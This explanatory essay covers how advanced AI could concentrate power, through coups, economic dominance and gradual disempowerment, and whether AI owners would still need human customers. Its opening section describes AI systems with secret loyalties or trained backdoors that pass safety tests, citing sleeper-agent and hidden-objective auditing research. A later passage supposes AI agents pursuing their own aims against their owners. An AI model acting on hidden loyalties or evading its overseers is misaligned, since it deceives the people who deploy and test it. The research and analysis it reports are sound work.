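A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve someone other than its apparent user or owner. An army might test such a system, find that it obeyed every lawful order, and deploy it without knowing whom it would obey in a crisis. Davidson and colleagues think the danger is greatest inside AI companies, particularly ones that have replaced most of their staff with AI, because few people would be left to notice. AI systems increasingly help build their successors, so a hidden loyalty might pass from one generation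 to the next.

Some experiments suggest that developers can build hidden behaviour into a model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other institutions trained language models to behave badly only when a particular cue appeared, and found that standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour. Hidden aims can sometimes be detected, though. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a concealed aim, and the three teams with access to its inner workings and training data found it. Neither experiment involved loyalty to a person, and the hidden aim in the second was fairly simple. A government that buys finished systems from a company may also have much less access than those three teams had.

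If a few executives or officials are the only people able to use AI far more capable than everyone else's, they can use it to increase their own power, even if the AI is simply obedient and has no special loyalty to them. Leading companies may keep stronger models unreleased without seeking power, since they test models before release and hold some back as unsafe. But outsiders then can't judge from public products how large the gap between the companies' AI and everyone else's has become.

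In a post announcing their work, Davidson and colleagues point out that this danger closely resembles a takeover by AI itself. In both cases superhuman AI seizes power, either for itself or for a small group. Anyone who thinks AI could never overpower a government should therefore doubt both scenarios. Someone who finds an AI takeover plausible needs a reason to think the same systems would be harmless when they obey a person. One possible reason is that people have more to lose than machines do, and most company heads and presidents don't want to stage a coup.

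Davidson and colleagues think that someone who seized power in the country that leads in superhuman AI, probably the United States, might be able to go on to dominate the rest of the world. This is the most speculative step in the argument, because other nuclear-armed states would have strong reasons to resist.

### Power without a coup

Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile and co-wrote the work on coups, described in an interview with 80,000 Hours a future in which nobody overthrows the government. Elections continue, and the candidate who promises voters the best handouts wins. People accept this because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs settles foreign policy, decides what to invest in and shapes what people believe.

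Wealth from AI could become political power in several ways. A company that paid most of a government's taxes could threaten to move elsewhere. A group whose economy outgrew the rest of the world's could ignore governments altogether. 80,000 Hours also considers the possibility that the leader in AI might be the first to reach and claim resources in space far greater than Earth's, though nobody knows whether anyone could defend such claims. Its profile calls all of these economic routes quite speculative.

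Most people, including most of those who are powerful now, would lose from any of this and would have good reason to unite against it, but they can do so only if they understand what is happening. Companies and governments may keep their best systems secret, and events may move too fast for anyone without those systems to follow. People may also come to rely on AI advice that is biased towards the companies that built the systems, whether by design or because nobody checked. A group with enough AI could run a separate lobbying campaign for every member of a legislature, tailored to what each one wants to hear. 80,000 Hours concedes that this is the least studied of its three routes and that people may prove hard to manipulate.

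AI could also make the public harder to fool. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, suggests that citizens could use AI agents to check whether politicians' claims fit the evidence and their earlier statements, which now takes time and expertise that few voters have. This would work better if citizens could choose among many independent AI systems, because they could compare answers and catch a biased one. If two companies supply every agent in the country, the bias may be impossible to see.

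The 80,000 Hours profile combines the routes in an invented scenario. In 2029, a company called Apex AI builds a system that can do AI research as well as human scientists. The US government, fearing China, puts all AI development under a secret council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes blocking a merger between Apex and its main rival, the council's economic models predict collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped. Three years later, Apex and its partner effectively control the council. They could dictate terms to other countries but never need to, because their systems already steer every major decision.

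The scenario depends on strong assumptions. The US economy triples by 2035, growing about 20% a year from 2029, while other countries stagnate, even though China began its own intelligence explosion within months of Apex's. But the failed attempt to block the merger is believable on much weaker assumptions, only that officials depend on a company's systems to judge the company and expect to lose a lot by refusing it.

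### A state that lives on AI profits

People could lose their influence even if nobody tried to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have stayed roughly in line with human interests because they needed human participation to thrive. As machines become better and cheaper at each task, an employer or a ministry that insists on using people falls behind those that don't. The companies that benefit spend some of their growing wealth on changing laws and public opinion in their favour. That makes it harder for people to use the state to protect their place in the economy, so the companies grow even richer.

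Taxation is the clearest example of how this could work. In 2025, individual income taxes and payroll taxes made up more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, and corporate income tax about a tenth, according to government figures. Most of that individual income is pay for work, though some comes from shares and property. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits will have little incentive to ensure their citizens are represented.

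Suppose households pay $80 of every $100 in tax and companies pay the other $20. A tax strike by every household would bankrupt the state. If automation then cuts what households pay to $10 and raises what AI companies pay to $190, the government has twice as much revenue, and the same strike would cost it only 5% of that, far less than it could lose if one large AI company left.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series that compares AI with oil. A government funded by oil can neglect its schools and hospitals, because its oil income doesn't depend on an educated and healthy public.

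The comparison is useful because political scientists have studied oil states for decades. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross examined 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after accounting for income and other differences. He suggested that oil money lets governments tax people lightly, buy support and pay for more policing. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), he reported that oil states were about 50% more likely to be authoritarian than countries without oil.

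Dependence on oil may be a result of authoritarian rule rather than its cause, since few people dare to invest in anything else under a corrupt dictator. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to get round this problem by following countries over long periods rather than comparing one with another. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and in many of their tests countries became less so.

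Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that studying the whole period together obscures a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Then governments nationalised the industry and collected the money themselves. Andersen and Ross found that after this, oil did make autocracies less likely to become democratic. If they are right, a valuable resource frees a government from depending on its citizens only when the government receives the income from it.

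Norway is the usual counterexample. It had been a democracy for generations when it struck oil in 1969, and it saves most of the proceeds in a public fund under rules that limit how much the government may spend each year. It remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. This is good evidence that strong institutions can survive a windfall if they exist before it arrives. But the Norwegian government still gets most of its budget from the ordinary economy, in which Norwegians work and pay tax. Norway's experience therefore can't show what would happen to a democracy whose government could manage without its people.

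AI could make a government less dependent on its citizens than oil ever has. Even the richest oil monarchy has to hire police who might refuse an order, whereas AI could replace them. But oil lies in the ground, usually under state ownership, while AI profits go first to private companies that may be based abroad. A state that failed to tax those profits would be poor and weak, and power would move to the companies instead.

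A heavy tax on AI profits could share the gains from AI and support the whole population, but it would also give the government an income that doesn't depend on the population's work. Several Gulf monarchies already give their citizens generous benefits but little say in government. The evidence on oil as a whole suggests that such income helps existing autocracies last. It gives much less reason to expect an established democracy to collapse, at least while its people can still withhold their work.

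### How likely is extreme concentration?

In a Forethought newsletter post, nonplus estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people will control the future, and attributes most of that risk to routes that involve a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and the elected leader of a democracy teaming up with a leading AI company. Routes led only by the head of an AI company account for about 8 of the 23 percentage points.

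Company heads rank lower mainly because their own government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. The export order of June 2026 is a small example, since a single government department got Anthropic to switch off its two best models. It is weaker evidence about the future, because Anthropic chose to comply and had no superhuman AI to resist with. Government oversight also protects less well against the other routes to power, and a head of government could do more with a stronger hold over AI companies.

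These figures apply only if obedient superintelligence arrives this century. To get an overall probability, someone who gives that a 50% chance should halve the figures, to 11.5% and, for company heads, 4%, then add any risk that remains if the assumptions fail.

Splitting a question into smaller gut judgments, as nonplus does, can expose a weak step, but it can also multiply errors. If a route needs four things to happen, each with a 50% chance once the previous one has happened, its overall chance is about 6%. If each estimate should have been 40%, the overall chance is under 3%, and if each should have been 60%, it is 13%. Nobody can judge the chance of a president conspiring with an AI company to within ten percentage points. The ranking of the routes is probably more informative than the totals, because it rests on a reason that others can examine.

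For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Over three rounds, the experts rated 24 risks, judging severity only for risks within their expertise. On average, they gave AI-driven centralisation of power an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carry on as they are. The 95% confidence interval of 12% to 25% describes uncertainty about the experts' average opinion, not about the actual risk.

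The 18% doesn't confirm the 23%, because the experts were looking five years ahead and considering a much broader danger, which included the unfair distribution of AI's benefits and rising inequality. The survey counted harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy. A loss of $100 billion is less than 0.1% of what the world produces in a year, so AI could easily cause one without bringing a small group close to controlling the future. The survey also contains a figure of 23.5%, but that is the share of experts who named centralisation of power among their three greatest concerns. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8%.

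The survey is more useful for comparing risks. The experts thought practical, cost-effective measures would reduce the chance of catastrophe from about 17% to 7% for competition between AI developers, but only from 18% to 11% for centralisation of power. One participant called centralisation perhaps the hardest risk to reduce, because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to profit from it. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the measures vague, so some experts may have pictured a disclosure rule and others the break-up of the largest companies.

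## Do the owners of AI need human customers?

If the owners of AI really need customers, that need would restrain them even if courts and elections stopped working.

### The argument at its strongest

Brackwater's 40,000 employees spend most of their pay on other firms' products, and other firms' employees buy Brackwater's washing machines. Each firm's wages therefore fund some of the other firms' sales. A firm that replaces its staff with AI saves money straight away, but if every firm does the same, they all lose customers.

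Mass production makes the argument stronger. Suppose Brackwater spends $300 million designing a new washing machine and equipping a factory to make it, and then $200 making each one. If three million households buy one, a price of $300 covers the costs. If only 3,000 rich households can afford one, the price has to be $100,200. Rich people benefit from mass markets too. A billionaire carries much the same phone as a student because hundreds of millions of buyers have shared the cost of designing it.

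The best-known version of the argument is a story about Walter Reuther, who led the American car workers' union. Henry Ford II shows him round an automated factory and asks how he will get the robots to pay union dues. Reuther asks how Ford will get them to buy cars. O'Toole (2014), in *Quote in the News*, found that Reuther described such an exchange from the early 1950s, but with an unnamed "company official" rather than Ford. O'Toole's earliest evidence comes from a union conference on automation in November 1954. The union published a report to that conference as *Automation* (1955), with an introduction by Reuther.

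Reuther meant the point seriously. According to Time's *Automation*, he told a congressional committee that 41 workers on one engine-block line were doing a job that had once taken 117, and he warned of mass unemployment. That didn't happen, and US employers now have about three times as many people on their payrolls as in the mid-1950s. People who lost one job mostly found another and went on buying cars, so nobody had to answer Reuther's question. Full automation would leave displaced workers with no other jobs to move to.

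In *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, former US labour secretary Robert Reich (2026) argues that AI companies are worth little without demand for what they make, and that people who have lost their incomes can't supply that demand. He doesn't expect shorter working weeks to help, because employers will pay four days' wages for four days' work. He suggests several ways to share the gains, including a public fund that would own half of all AI shares, and hopes that AI leaders will realise how much they need "a consuming public". Even if his forecast of millions of lost jobs comes true, his conclusion depends on the further assumption that companies cannot prosper without ordinary people's spending.

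### Where do the lost wages go?

Economists can add up a country's output by asking who bought it:

Output = household consumption + investment + government spending + net exports

Investment here means spending on new things that help produce more, such as factories, data centres and software. Buying existing shares doesn't count, because it only changes who owns a company. The world's net exports are zero, since every export is another country's import.

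Suppose an economy without foreign trade produces 100 units. Workers consume 45, owners consume 15, firms invest 25 and the government buys 15. AI then takes nearly all the jobs, and workers' spending falls to 5. Output can stay at 100 only if combined spending by owners, firms and the government rises from 55 to 95.

The owners would have the money for this. Suppose for simplicity that workers spend all their pay and that owners pay all the taxes, which exactly cover government spending. Before automation, firms sell 100 units, pay 45 in wages and make 55 in pre-tax profits. If they still sell 100 units after automation but pay only 5 in wages, profits rise to 95. Total purchasing power is unchanged, and the 40 that has moved from workers to owners is just enough to buy, directly or through taxes, what workers no longer buy.

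But firms earn those profits only if somebody buys the goods. The table compares what happens if the others spend more, if they spend as before, and if investment falls.

| | Before automation | Others spend 40 more | Others spend as before | Investment falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' consumption | 45 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Owners' consumption | 15 | 25 | 15 | 15 |
| Investment | 25 | 45 | 25 | 10 |
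| Government spending | 15 | 25 | 15 | 15 |
| **Output** | **100** | **100** | **60** | **45** |
| Profits before tax | 55 | 95 | 55 | 40 |
| Profits after tax | 40 | 70 | 40 | 25 |

The third case is the surprising one. Output falls by 40%, yet total profits stay the same, because firms have lost 40 in sales and saved 40 in wages. The Polish economist Michał Kalecki explained the general rule in *Theory of Economic Dynamics* (1954). Under the simple assumptions used here, it is:

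Profits after tax = owners' consumption + investment

Workers' spending does not appear in the equation because firms as a group pay out wages and then receive them back as sales, so they can't get richer by selling to their own employees. Kalecki added that owners can decide to consume or invest more but can't decide to earn more, so their spending determines their profits.

This undermines the simplest form of the customer argument, in which something true of one firm is assumed to hold for all firms together. Brackwater gains when other firms pay well, because it collects some of the money without having paid it out. Owners as a group don't gain, because the money one firm collects this way was paid out by another.

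The argument can still work, though, if investment falls. Firms build factories because they expect to sell the output. If 40% of the economy's capacity is idle because workers have stopped shopping, few firms will want to build more. In the last column, investment falls from 25 to 10, and profits after tax fall from 40 to 25. A collapse in mass consumption can therefore hurt owners badly, but only if they respond by investing less and nobody else spends more.

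It would also hurt some owners much more than others. Brackwater could fail even if total profits held up, while firms that make rockets or data centres might do very well. So manufacturers of everyday goods, supermarkets and landlords would have a selfish reason to defend ordinary people's incomes. The founder of Brackwater could avoid the loss by selling early and buying shares in a chip maker, but somebody else would then own Brackwater.

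### What could replace workers' spending?

In the United States, 40% of output is about $13 trillion a year. If 25 people had to replace that much spending through their own consumption, each would have to spend about $520 billion a year, more than twenty times NASA's annual budget. No one could personally consume that much, so such a small group would have to put most of the new spending into projects. A larger class of owners could consume more in total.

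An owner with a workforce of machines and large enough ambitions would not run out of things to build. Elon Musk, for example, has said for years that he wants to build a self-sustaining city on Mars. Stateline's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%* (2026) reports that he became the world's first trillionaire in June 2026, when his rocket and AI company SpaceX joined the stock market. He can't spend a trillion dollars of shares as if it were cash, though, because he would have to find buyers or lenders first.

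Weapons, research and computing power could also use up almost any amount of output. Two rival countries can keep buying weapons without either feeling it has enough. Data centres run AI that can help design better data centres, so their owner has a reason to build more as long as each generation pays for the next.

The Second World War offers some evidence that the make-up of spending can change quickly. Between 1940 and 1944, US government purchases rose from about 15% of output to nearly half, while household consumption fell from about 70% to about half. Car makers switched from civilian cars to tanks and aircraft, and the economy boomed. But household consumption's share fell by only about 20 percentage points, compared with 30 in the example, where consumption by owners and workers together falls from 60 to 30 if output stays at 100. Ordinary people also earned good wages during the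 war and saved much of them, which helped pay for the cars and houses they bought afterwards.

China has gone further in peacetime, with households buying only about 40% of the country's output for most of the past two decades and investment taking a similar share. But Mao (2025) points out in *Beyond AI Taking Jobs* that such investment booms have tended to fade, citing China, the Soviet Union and the United States. Companies and governments run out of investments that bring a worthwhile return. Empty apartment blocks count as output in the year builders finish them, but they give nobody a reason to build more.

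Owners might also save their extra income without investing it. A rich family that buys an existing office block hasn't ordered anything new. If the seller uses the proceeds to buy another existing asset, asset prices rise, but factories get no new orders. Atif Mian, Ludwig Straub and Amir Sufi found a pattern like this in *The Saving Glut of the Rich* (2020). The richest 1% of Americans began saving much more in the early 1980s, but investment did not rise with their saving. The money went largely into loans to the government and to other households.

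Loans to households can hide a shortage of spending for years, because people keep spending borrowed money. Under full automation, loans would probably hide it for less time, since lenders would have little reason to trust borrowers who will never have another job.

Falling share prices could turn a shortage into a slump. Investors who expect sales to collapse sell their shares, which makes it harder for companies to raise money. The companies then cancel investment that would have kept sales up. Unemployed homeowners stop paying their mortgages, which damages the banks. Owners could then lose a great deal even though they still have the machines to produce everything they did before.

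Governments can fight a slump by cutting interest rates, borrowing the idle savings and spending them, or taxing owners who refuse to spend. None of these measures requires giving the money to the public. Ordering a fleet of warships would fill the gap in the table just as well as building hospitals, and a government under the influence of a few owners might prefer the warships.

### Could machines become the customers?

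Mao goes further and argues that an economy has no basic need for human consumption. He thinks human consumers have mattered because they also drive progress. The car made other industries more productive by helping people get around, and those people then invented and organised the next round of improvements. If AI can itself invent things and spread them through the economy, spending on AI could play the same role. Mao imagines AI-run companies trading mainly with one another until their economy is much larger than the consumer market. He thinks this change could begin gradually, before AI becomes superhuman.

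*When AIs become consumers* (Rushkoff, 2025) describes a future in which AI agents would earn digital currency by working for companies, then spend it on energy, memory and processing power so that they could work better. Rushkoff, who writes about technology and society, attributes this vision to technology billionaires but quotes none of them. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) includes a related prediction that future agents "will pay their own bills for the compute they run on". *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) takes the idea to its worst conclusion in one of several invented scenarios. Robots become the main producers and consumers, stock markets rise while people grow poorer, and landowners cover farmland with solar panels because machines pay more for electricity than people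 can pay for food.

Trade between AI agents would not necessarily add to output. Suppose a company pays an agent $100 to design a pump, and the agent spends $60 on computing power. Both payments are sales, but the national accounts treat the $60 as part of the cost of the design and don't add it to the $100. US producers' combined sales are already nearly twice the country's output, because most products pass through several firms before reaching a final buyer. Replacing those firms' staff with agents would change who handles the trade, but the products would still need a final buyer.

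An economist might object that all investment must eventually serve somebody's wants. A pump helps run a mine, the mine supplies a steelworks, and the steelworks supplies a factory. If nobody ever wants what the factory makes, the whole chain is pointless, and investors will eventually notice.

But the chain can be very long, as the mathematician John von Neumann showed in a model published in English in 1945. In the model, workers consume only what they need to live, and everything else they produce goes back into making more. This economy doesn't run short of demand, and it grows as fast as its technology allows. If machines replace the workers, fuel and spare parts take the place of food. A factory could build robots that build more factories, year after year, without any human customers.

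The objection is right that such an economy would still need a purpose, but that purpose could be one person's goals rather than the comfort of several billion people. An owner might want more robots than a rival has, a longer life, or a telescope the size of a city. An owner who mainly wants power has the least need for customers, because the growing stock of machines is itself what that owner wants.

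All this assumes that the agents obey their owners. An agent that spent money on its own aims would be a customer in the full sense, and a problem for its owner. According to the Axios prediction, such agents will answer to people only partially, if at all. Human owners might then become unnecessary too. Mao warns that even the winners might not last long, because owning a company through shares depends on people continuing to agree that shares confer ownership.

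### An owner who sells nothing

An owner whose machines can make whatever the owner wants would not need customers, just as a family that grows its own food and builds its own barn can get by without them.

The founder of Brackwater sells washing machines for money to buy steel, surgery, bodyguards and houses. Under full automation, the founder's own machines could mine the ore, perform the surgery, guard the gate and build the house. The founder would then no longer need to sell washing machines to the public to get these things. If the public had no money, the founder could stop making washing machines and set the robots to work on something else.

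If a company had no customers, it would earn nothing, and its founder's shares might become worthless, because their price depends on what other people will pay for them. But the founder would still control the company's robots, and through them could command more labour than any employer in history.

In practice, the founder would probably still need some things from other people, which might include land, minerals, patents or chipmaking machines, and would have to offer something in return. But the founder would have reason to trade only with people who own such things, such as a farmer whose field lies above a lithium deposit. A family that needed a washing machine but owned nothing scarce would have no leverage. A few thousand owners could specialise and trade with one another, and so have much of the variety of a modern economy while leaving out most of humanity.

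The owners of AI might lose some of the benefits of mass production, such as phones whose design costs are shared among millions of buyers. AI would reduce that loss by making design much cheaper. If Brackwater's $300 million of preparation fell to $3 million, a washing machine for 3,000 buyers would cost $1,200 instead of $100,200. Some products would still need enormous volumes, such as advanced chips, for which a single factory can cost more than $20 billion. But data centres can buy chips in those volumes even without demand from phone buyers.

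Many billionaires keep earning long after they have more than they can use, which suggests that they want money partly to compete with one another. They could continue that contest without selling to ordinary people, because Kalecki's rule shows that owners can make large profits by selling to one another. They could also compete over who has the largest fleet or the first city on Mars. Some would want admirers as well. Ordinary people could withhold their admiration, but they don't need purchasing power to give it.

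So an owner in this position doesn't need human customers, but the position is hard to reach. The machines must do physical as well as intellectual work and maintain and replace themselves, and the owner must have secure access to energy and materials. No company in 2026 comes close to meeting these conditions. Self-sufficiency also isn't enough to dominate others. An owner with a self-sufficient island would be safe from a consumer boycott but would have little power over a country like China.

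### Who pays for AI in 2026?

AI companies today depend on customers about as much as any large business does. OpenAI's revenue is about $50 billion a year, according to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, cites the company's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that it took in about $10 billion in the third quarter and that businesses supplied more than half of this for the first time.

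Governments buy AI too, but on a smaller scale. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. The full $200 million would be less than half a percent of OpenAI's current annual revenue.

The shift towards business customers weakens the link between AI companies and ordinary shoppers, at least at first. Suppose an employer pays $20,000 a year for AI that replaces a clerk on $80,000. The AI company gains $20,000 and the employer saves $60,000. For a while, AI companies can grow by helping their customers cut their wage bills. If enough clerks stop spending, employers will later lose sales and may cancel their AI subscriptions.

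The wider US economy still depends heavily on households. In *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter*, Brown (2026) reports the government's first estimate that consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 3.8% and contributed 2.5 percentage points to growth. Those two figures imply that households buy about two-thirds of output. Business investment grew faster, at nearly 13%, led by computers and related equipment. Trade subtracted 3.3 points, partly because companies imported so many chips. A data centre full of chips from Taiwan adds to American investment, but much of the spending on it creates output in Taiwan.

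In November the government raised its third-quarter growth figure to 4.3%, mainly because of stronger investment and consumer spending (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). The AI boom has therefore added to growth without replacing consumption's role in it. But spending can pause quickly. In October personal income rose by 0.7% while inflation-adjusted consumer spending didn't grow (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). People saved the difference. One month proves little, but it is a small example of income that doesn't turn into demand.

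Mao lists signs that an economy is starting to manage without consumers. They include high unemployment and low inflation despite strong growth, household consumption falling as a share of output, and rising profits from sales between businesses combined with lower spending on staff. The US figures mostly don't match these signs. Prices in October were 3.8% higher than a year earlier, and in the first estimate for the third quarter, consumption grew slightly faster than output. Corporate profits rose by $206 billion, but profits also rise in ordinary booms.

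According to *Η οικονομία του 10%* ("The 10% Economy"; Κουσάκη, 2026), the richest 10% of Americans now account for almost half of consumption, the highest share since 1989. If households buy two-thirds of output, the other 90% buy only about a third of it. Companies can evidently thrive while a minority of people does much of the spending.

That doesn't mean a few owners could replace all other customers. The richest tenth is more than 13 million households. Many live on salaries, as a surgeon or software manager might, and would lose that income under full automation. The estimate also depends on how researchers measure spending, and the US government's household survey suggests a much lower share. Liebergen (2026), in *The spending gap between wealthy and lower-income Americans may be narrowing*, reports newer data suggesting that the gap is shrinking, along with economists' warnings that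 poorer households' use of credit may make those data misleading.

### The years before self-sufficiency

The customer argument is much stronger while AI companies are still building the machines that might one day let them do without customers. During that time they have to pay for chips, electricity, buildings and staff.

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October and has since gone public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the filing that the company has raised $141 billion, still has $131 billion, and brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. But it has also committed to about $800 billion of computing power. Its cash would cover about a sixth of that, so the rest has to come from customers, lenders or new investors.

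Investors can free AI companies from depending on customers only temporarily, because they buy shares in the expectation of future profits, which for now means future sales. If the public's income collapsed next year and businesses cut their spending, AI companies would probably find it harder to raise money just when they needed it most. Investors should also worry about what happens if the companies succeed, because an owner who no longer needed to raise money would have less reason to pay dividends. Small shareholders would then have to rely on the courts to get their share of what the machines produced.

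According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's central business plan is to "close the loop" by having AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Customers are therefore paying for research that could eventually make them less important. A company with no plan to abandon its customers would make the same investment if it simply wanted the best product.

Some AI companies already keep their strongest models to themselves. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff heavily used an unreleased model for coding and other work, and that the company had no plans to sell access to it. Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions it trains and tests without intending to release.

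*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, found that by November many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. People at both companies were discussing whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

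The motive in these discussions is safety, and keeping a model internal would not free either company from needing customers. Mills describes one option in which a company keeps the model but sells products made with it, in areas such as science, mathematics and business software, much as a drug company sells pills but keeps its laboratory to itself. The company would still need buyers, but it would no longer have to share its most capable AI to make money, so rivals and the public could fall further behind while its sales continued to grow.

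It is uncertain how long owners will need human customers, because that depends on robots and chip factories as much as on AI models. If building an independent supply chain takes decades, owners will need a working economy around them until then, and a collapse in mass spending would put their plans at risk. If superhuman AI can build one in a few years, large cash reserves or a friendly government might be enough to keep a company running in the meantime. In either case, owners share the risk of lost spending, but each employer decides alone whether to replace its own staff.

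## Would firms stop replacing the workers who buy their products?

In the model presented in *The AI Layoff Trap*, a March 2026 paper by Falk and Tsoukalas, employers would not hold back from automating even if they fully understood the danger of losing their customers. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, while other firms bear most of the lost sales when that worker has less to spend. Economists call this loss to other firms a demand externality.

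### How the model works

Suppose that Brackwater is one of ten equal firms that make household goods, each with 40,000 jobs. Every job costs the firm a wage w of $100,000 a year, and AI could do it for c = $30,000. The saving on each automated job is

s = w − c = $70,000

Workers who lose their jobs recover a fraction η of their pay, through new jobs or benefits. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the sector's products. If η is 30%, a displaced worker loses $70,000 a year. If λ is 50%, half of that would have gone to the ten firms, so together they lose sales of

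ℓ = λ(1 − η)w = $35,000

Brackwater makes a tenth of the sector's sales, so it loses only $3,500 in sales when it automates one of its jobs. The other nine firms together lose $31,500.

Installing AI costs money too. The model assumes that firms start with the easiest jobs and that each additional job costs more to automate. Once a firm has automated a share α of its jobs, automating the next one costs kα. With k at $100,000, that is $10,000 when a tenth of the jobs are automated and $50,000 when half are. These figures scale up illustrative values from the paper, which sets w and k at 1.

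Brackwater's profit for each of its original jobs is then

P + sα − ℓᾱ − kα²/2

Here P is the profit without any automation, α is the share of jobs that Brackwater automates, and ᾱ is the average share across all N firms. The last term adds up the conversion costs. When Brackwater raises its own share by one percentage point, the average rises by only a tenth of a point. Automating one more job therefore adds s − ℓ/N − kα to its profit, and it should continue until this reaches zero:

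α = (s − ℓ/N)/k = 66.5%

If the ten firms chose together, the average would rise as fast as each firm's own share, and each would have to count the whole loss of sales:

α = (s − ℓ)/k = 35%

The table shows the results in dollars per original job, assuming that customers with other sources of income spend a fixed $100,000 in the sector for each of those jobs.

| | No automation | Firms choose together | Firms choose alone |
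|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs automated | 0% | 35% | 66.5% |
| Sales | 150,000 | 137,750 | 126,725 |
| Wages | 100,000 | 65,000 | 33,500 |
| Payments for AI | 0 | 10,500 | 19,950 |
| Conversion costs | 0 | 6,125 | 22,111 |
| **Profit** | **50,000** | **56,125** | **51,164** |
| Workers' income, including what they recover | 100,000 | 75,500 | 53,450 |

Because each firm chooses alone, the firms miss out on about four-fifths of the profit they could have gained from AI. For Brackwater, that is nearly $200 million a year. Its owners still end up slightly richer than before, while the workers lose almost half their income.

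Brackwater can't solve this problem by setting an example. If it stops at 35% while the other nine continue to 66.5%, its profit falls to about $46,200 per job, less than before anyone automated. If the others stop at 35% and Brackwater continues to 66.5%, it makes about $61,100. In both cases, going to 66.5% earns it about $5,000 more per job than stopping at 35%, so its best choice doesn't depend on what the others do. Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, identifies this as Karl Marx's idea that competition forces firms to do things that make sense for each of them but damage the economy they all need.

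### Monopolies and nearly free AI

A monopolist would stop after automating 35% of jobs, because it would bear all the lost sales itself. Concentrated ownership can therefore slow automation, but the effect weakens as more firms enter. Two firms would automate 52.5% of jobs and four about 61%, so a market with a few large firms behaves much more like a competitive one than a monopoly. The monopolist stops only because going further would reduce its profit. Nothing in the model prevents it from overcharging its customers or spending its profits on political influence.

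Even a monopolist considers only the sales it loses in its own market when it replaces workers. If Brackwater owned the entire household goods sector, it would still ignore what its former workers no longer spend on food and rent. Only someone who owned most of the economy would take most of the lost sales into account, and that person would already have the kind of power that the need for customers was supposed to prevent.

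The model represents AI companies only through c, the price employers pay for AI. In the example, employers spend almost twice as much on AI when they compete as when they restrain themselves together. If that money goes to the companies that control the AI, they benefit from the race and have less reason than anyone to want it to end.

The baseline model's formulas have another consequence for power, though it isn't one of the paper's propositions. As AI becomes nearly free, its cost c approaches zero and the saving s approaches the full wage w. The lost demand ℓ can't exceed w, because workers can't cut their spending by more than they earned. So s is eventually at least as large as ℓ, and owners as a group gain from automating. The exception is the extreme case where workers spent every dollar in the sector and recover none of their lost income, in which owners only break even before conversion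 costs.

If AI were free in the example, firms deciding together would automate 65% of jobs, while firms deciding separately would automate 96.5%. Competition would still waste about $5,000 of profit per original job, but the owners would be about $16,200 better off than without AI. If conversion also became cheap, owners who coordinated perfectly would automate every job.

The owners' problem is worst when AI is only slightly cheaper than people. Suppose AI can do a $100,000 job for $80,000. Each replacement saves $20,000 but eliminates $35,000 of sales, so firms choosing together would automate nothing. Ten firms choosing alone would automate 16.5% of jobs, and each would end up about $3,800 per job poorer than at the start. Owners therefore share the strongest interest in restraint when AI is barely cheaper than people, and little or none once it is far cheaper. The need for customers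 would restrain the controllers of superhuman AI only if that interest were instead strongest when AI was far cheaper.

### Why an automation tax works in the model and a basic income doesn't

Falk and Tsoukalas test several policies by asking whether each changes what a firm gains from automating one more job. Universal basic income (UBI), an equal regular payment to everyone, does not change that gain. If every adult receives $10,000 a year, Brackwater sells more washing machines and people live better. But workers receive the money whether or not they have a job, so replacing one still saves Brackwater $70,000 and costs it $3,500 in sales. Higher profits might also attract new firms, leaving every firm with a smaller share of the market and less reason to limit automation.

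A tax on profits would not slow automation. If the government takes 40% of whatever Brackwater earns, the choice that earned the most before tax still earns the most after it. Using the revenue to support displaced workers would still reduce the damage.

Giving workers shares would reduce automation slightly, because workers would spend part of the profits on the sector's products. If all ten firms gave their workers half of their profits, they would automate 65.5% of jobs, one percentage point less than without profit sharing. No firm would do this voluntarily, because each dollar it gave workers would bring back only five cents in sales.

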